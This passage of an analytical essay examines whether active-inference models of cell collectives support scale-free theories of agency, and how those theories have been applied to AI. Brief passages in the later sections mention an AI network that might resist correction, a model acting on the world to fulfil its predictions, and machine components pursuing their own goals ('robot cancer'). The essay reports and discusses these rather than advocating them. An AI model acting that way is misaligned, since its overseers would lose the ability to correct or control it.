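| Split cement gland (the organ tadpoles cling with) | 27 | 19 | 0 |
| Malformed gut | 12 | 9 | 7 |

The fourth trial accounted for 55 of the 81 abnormal faces and 46 of the 76 cases of oedema. Without it, abnormal faces affected 26 of 500 treated embryos and no controls, and oedema affected 30 treated embryos and 7 controls. Pio-Lopez and colleagues call the levels of abnormality significant, but the trials varied so much that an ordinary t-test on the six differences between treated and control groups gives a p-value of about 0.17 for faces. Their paper does not include this test. The treated counts in the second and third trials are also identical for all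 six defects, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Still, abnormal faces appeared in five of the six treated groups and in no control group, so the drug probably caused them, though how often it does so is much less clear.

It is harder to tell whether these defects are evidence of inference. Pio-Lopez and colleagues call the prediction surprising and say that no other existing model of development implies it. But Pinet and colleagues had already deformed tadpole faces with thioridazine in 2019, and Pio-Lopez and colleagues cite earlier work in which Sullivan and Levin produced facial and gut defects with drugs acting on dopamine and other neurotransmitters. A biologist who knew those results would have expected malformed tadpoles without any theory of precision.

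Thioridazine could also harm embryos in many ways unrelated to precision. Antipsychotics act on serotonin and adrenaline receptors as well as dopamine receptors, and the paper notes that serotonin has a role in early development. The experiment used one drug at one dose and did not measure how strongly any cell weighted its signals. The simulated body developed defects whether sensory precision was too high or too low, so the model predicts defects whichever way a drug shifts precision.

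Predicting particular defects would have provided much stronger evidence, but Pio-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these early models are not detailed enough to predict how a specific disturbance will change anatomy. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the cell model. In a better test, researchers would use one treatment that raises sensory precision and another that lowers it, predict a different body shape for each, and check whether the second treatment repairs the damage done by the first.

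## The argument that goals arise at many scales, and its use for AI

Goal-directedness is the tendency to reach the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. Regrowing worms appear to have it, and some researchers have built on this an argument that ends with machines:

1. Groups of cells reach the same body shape by different routes.
2. The cell model describes this as reducing the error between what cells sense and what a stored target predicts.
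3. Cells do this without a brain, so goal-directedness can occur at many scales, including those of molecules, cells, organisms and groups.
4. Agency in AI may therefore come in degrees too, and may appear at unexpected levels, such as in part of a neural network or in a group of programs.

Researchers call a theory of agency scale-free if it describes agents in the same terms at every level.

### Different routes to one shape

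There is good evidence that cells can reach the same shape in different ways. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe newts whose enlarged cells still build kidney tubules of normal size. Eight to ten cells normally form the ring of a tubule, but in an extreme case a single enormous cell bends around itself, leaving a hole in the middle. This produces the same structure by a different mechanism, since bending one cell depends on its internal skeleton, while joining many depends on signals between them. In another experiment, a salamander's tail grafted onto its flank slowly turned into a limb, and the cells at the tip became fingers even though they were undamaged.

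But a pendulum in thick syrup also ends up in the same place, wherever it starts and however often someone pushes it. Near the lowest point, its angle *θ* shrinks in proportion to its size:

d*θ*/d*t* = −*kθ*

Suppose we describe the pendulum as having a model that predicts an angle *θ* of zero, with a Gaussian variance of 1/*k*. Its surprise at angle *θ* is then ½*kθ*² plus a constant, and the slope is *kθ*. The pendulum therefore moves exactly down the slope of its surprise, though nothing inside it stores a prediction. So we can't conclude that a system has a target just because we can describe it as reducing error relative to one.

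A thermostat differs from a pendulum because someone can change its target by turning the dial, without altering the heater. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin offers two-headed flatworms as evidence that experimenters can likewise change a body's target without rewiring its cells. The worms are a better case than the pendulum, but a ball can also be knocked from one dip in a track to another, even though the track contains no description of either resting place. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers could set many different targets through the same medium and predict each result.

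Pezzulo and Levin describe some evidence of this kind. Experimenters changed the voltage of a few cells in frog embryos and got a complete eye in an abnormal place. The altered cells recruited untreated neighbours to help build it. Voltage can apparently trigger the growth of an organ as well as determine whether an animal grows one head or two, although frog cells already make eyes in every normal embryo.

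### Levin's test

Levin sees little problem in attributing some goal-directedness to a pendulum. He writes that "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics" and calls the simple feedback circuit the hydrogen atom of goal-directed activity. On this view, agency is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, and Levin thinks experiments have to determine how much of it a system has.

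He favours whichever description lets us predict and control a system most efficiently. Thermodynamics predicts what a thermos flask does, so we don't need to suppose that the flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, and a theory of its cognition wouldn't help anyone build a better one. Newton's laws alone can't predict where a live mouse will go from the top of a hill, so we also need a model of how it navigates and what it is after. A pigeon can learn to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts if someone rewards the right choices, but producing the same behaviour by controlling its neurons one by one is far beyond present technology.

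Levin applies the same thinking to networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually try to change such a network by altering its parts. In computer models, some of these networks show associative learning, so it might be possible to train them with a sequence of drug doses instead. The most attractive feature of the framework is that treating something as an agent suggests an experiment that can fail.

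The test also separates cells from pendulums, since talk of goals adds nothing to a pendulum's equation of motion. But the result depends on what the observer knows. The programmers of the eight simulated cells have the equations and can predict every movement without mentioning goals. Someone who had only watched the cells might predict more accurately by assuming they will rebuild the body after a cut. That assumption would fail if the programmers had altered the cells' receptors, just as it fails for tadpoles whose faces get worse after ivermectin. Levin accepts that estimates of agency depend on the observer and that new experiments can change them. He also says his hypotheses about voltage and body shape do not depend on the "minds everywhere" part of the framework.

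Levin compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium tracks nearby sugar, while a person can work to stabilise food prices over the next century. A group of salamander cells rebuilding a limb falls in between, with a goal much larger than any one cell.

The cell model is an odd illustration of this idea. Pezzulo and Levin write that no individual cell knows what a finger is and that the target belongs to the collective, but in the 2015 simulation every cell has the complete body plan. The simulation shows how cells can coordinate when each has a copy of a large goal, but not how a large goal could arise from parts that have only small ones.

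### Does "as if" mean "is"?

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston himself answers the complaint that cells and neurons do not really make inferences. He points out that the literature on the free energy principle is full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to", which refer to a mathematical equivalence. The equations for a brain's activity match those for inference, so at a suitable scale we may read the activity as inference. Similarly, an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity and lose nothing, although someone planning to land there needs to know about craters.

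Friston was commenting on *The Idealized Mind* (2025), a book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff. In his reply, *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff says that even the astronomer's description is exact only if the moon moves in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped track will reach the same height on the other. Real balls fall short because of friction and air resistance. He thinks this makes both ideas truths about an idealised model, but does not discredit them.

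Physicists can put friction back into Galileo's model and calculate how far short the ball will fall. The 2015 paper gives no way to calculate a similar correction for an embryo, and the later disputes over its lemma suggest that the correction could be large. Even if the equivalence is exact, an "as if" description cannot show that a cell stores a target, because the syrup pendulum also behaves exactly as if it were reducing its surprise.

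The philosopher Kate Nave makes a different objection in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). The free energy principle describes things that keep returning to a settled set of states. Organisms stay alive by continually replacing and changing what they are made of, so the variables needed to describe them may also change. If Nave is right, the principle fits pendulums better than living things. The eight-cell model is no answer to this objection, because its cells have no metabolism and the same variables describe them throughout.

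### How far ahead does a system look?

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose a way to distinguish cells from people within the theory. They grade goal-directedness by temporal depth, which is how far a system's generative model reaches into the past and future. They are sympathetic to Levin's work but think it treats goal-directedness as too uniform.

A cup of tea cools until it matches the room. This is a goal only in a very thin sense, and the rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature. A person who adds milk to the tea is considering what will happen if she drinks it now and what will happen if she doesn't. Beni and Friston say that such a person minimises expected free energy, which concerns the results of actions not yet taken:

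expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

Cost here is the surprise of unwanted sensations, such as a scalded tongue. To use made-up numbers, suppose she thinks the tea is equally likely to be safe or too hot, and a careful sip would tell her which. The sip has an expected information gain of ln 2, or 0.693. If its expected cost is 0.2, its expected free energy is −0.493. Doing nothing has no cost and teaches her nothing, so its expected free energy is zero. The sip is the better choice because its expected free energy is lower. To compare the two actions, she needs a model of two futures, at least one of which will never happen.

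Beni and Friston argue that evolution lacks advanced agency. Natural selection can look like foresight and can be described as minimising free energy, but it doesn't model what would happen under a different selection. They say that a single cell also lacks advanced agency, and that nesting Markov blankets is not enough to produce it, because some level of the system must have temporal depth.

The eight simulated cells score low on this measure. Each cell's belief changes gradually, so it keeps a trace of earlier signals, but the cell never compares the results of alternative moves before making one. Its target is a fixed arrangement, and it moves down the present slope of free energy. It is much nearer the thermostat than the tea drinker. The cells also do poorly by Levin's standard of intelligence, which includes the ability to move away from a goal temporarily to reach it later, because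 a cell stuck in a shallow minimum of free energy has no way of choosing to leave it.

Ranking systems by temporal depth would put a chess program that searches twenty moves ahead above a regenerating flatworm, even though its designers chose its goal and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Pezzulo and Levin want to measure separately how flexibly a system solves a problem, whether it can take on new kinds of problem, and how far it sets and maintains its own goals. The chess program and the worm would then differ in kind as well as degree, which seems right.

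### From cells to neural networks

The argument had appeared in writing on AI by 2022. In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Roman Leventov used the free energy principle and Levin's framework to treat neural networks as agents. Leventov drew on Levin's 2022 article and other recent papers, so the piece is connected to the eight-cell model only through Levin's later work. The problem raised by the syrup pendulum applies here too. If the principle makes a network an agent, it also makes many other things agents, and an engineer can't tell from the label alone whether the network plans ahead or would resist being corrected.

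Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the principle is close to a tautology and a poor guide to how any particular mind works. He also dislikes the way active inference conflates expecting something with wanting it. Leventov defends the principle as a general physical theory of agency, not a design for a mind. That distinction is fair, but it concedes much of Byrnes's point. Without details about a particular machine, a theory that applies to every design is little help in predicting what that machine will do.

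*Predictive Minds* (2023), by Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Leventov, treats large language models as atypical active inference agents. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explained that active inference is presented as a very general theory of agency in living systems, and that language models are not living but are "pretty smart". Kulveit and his co-authors thought the models of 2023 mostly fitted the theory but lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. They expected the loop to close, and thought a model might then begin to reduce its prediction errors by changing the world.

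This is more useful than a general claim that networks are agents, because it identifies a specific missing part. AI agents that run code and read the output have since closed some of the loop between action and observation, at least within a task. But they may not be acting to make their predictions come true, since developers also train them with rewards for finishing tasks, which could produce the same behaviour.

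More recent papers try to measure agency. *Active Inference* (2026) sorts AI systems into those with zero, intermediate and high agency. It combines active inference with empowerment, a measure of how much a system's actions can influence what it later senses. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) looks at instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal, and reports none that curiosity or empowerment could not describe. It also notes that nobody has a precise list of such goals. The result is only weak support, because a flexible enough theory might describe any goal on such a list. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which cites a later version of Levin's framework, doubts that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

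Other writers contrast organisms with machines. Bennett (2024) notes that living things adapt at every level, from cells to whole ecosystems, while most AI adapts only from the top down, and suggests that this helps explain why organisms learn from less data and use less energy. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) goes further, arguing that mainstream AI systems cannot truly care about anything because they are not alive. The many-scales argument gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Levin asks how many living cells a robot would need before it began to care, and thinks that no one can draw a convincing line.

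Among these writings on AI, Pezzulo and Levin's 2026 article has the most direct link to the eight-cell simulation. Both co-wrote the 2015 paper, and they cite it twice, once as evidence that cells already use predictive models and once as an example of signals guiding identical cells to their places. They describe those signals as bioelectric, but the simulated cells secreted chemicals, so the description makes the model look closer to the voltage experiments than it is.

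The article recommends that engineers build AI from partly independent components that can repair and reorganise themselves under a shared goal. It bases this recommendation on many living systems, and the simulation adds little support. The article discloses that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from a company that plans to work on bio-inspired AI. To its credit, it also acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether nested Markov blankets extend from cells to organisms and societies, and it recommends testing systems by disturbing them and looking for failures, instead of trusting how capable they appear.

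### When the parts disagree

Building a machine from independent parts creates a risk that the parts will pursue their own goals. Pezzulo and Levin compare this to cancer, in which cells disconnect from their neighbours and go back to surviving, migrating and reproducing as single cells do. They think "robot cancer" is not a problem yet because the parts of present machines have very little autonomy.

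A scale-free theory needs to describe such conflicts. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that AI alignment lacks good mathematics for agents made of other agents. If several agents vote and the result is a contract, for example, the parts are agents but the result is not. Kulveit wants the whole and its parts to be the same type of object, so that one theory can describe both.

Active inference seems able to describe goals at many scales, since a cell and a body can each have a Markov blanket and a generative model. It explains much less about how parts with different goals bargain, compete or form a coalition. The 2015 simulation doesn't address this, because its eight cells all share one model of the body. Two cells may get in each other's way when they head for the same place, but the same final arrangement suits all eight.

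To represent a real conflict, a modeller would have to give some of the simulated cells a different body plan from the rest, much like mixing stem cells from round-headed and pointed-headed flatworms. The 2015 paper does not include such a simulation, and its argument that every cell can reach its lowest free energy in the same finished body would not apply to one.
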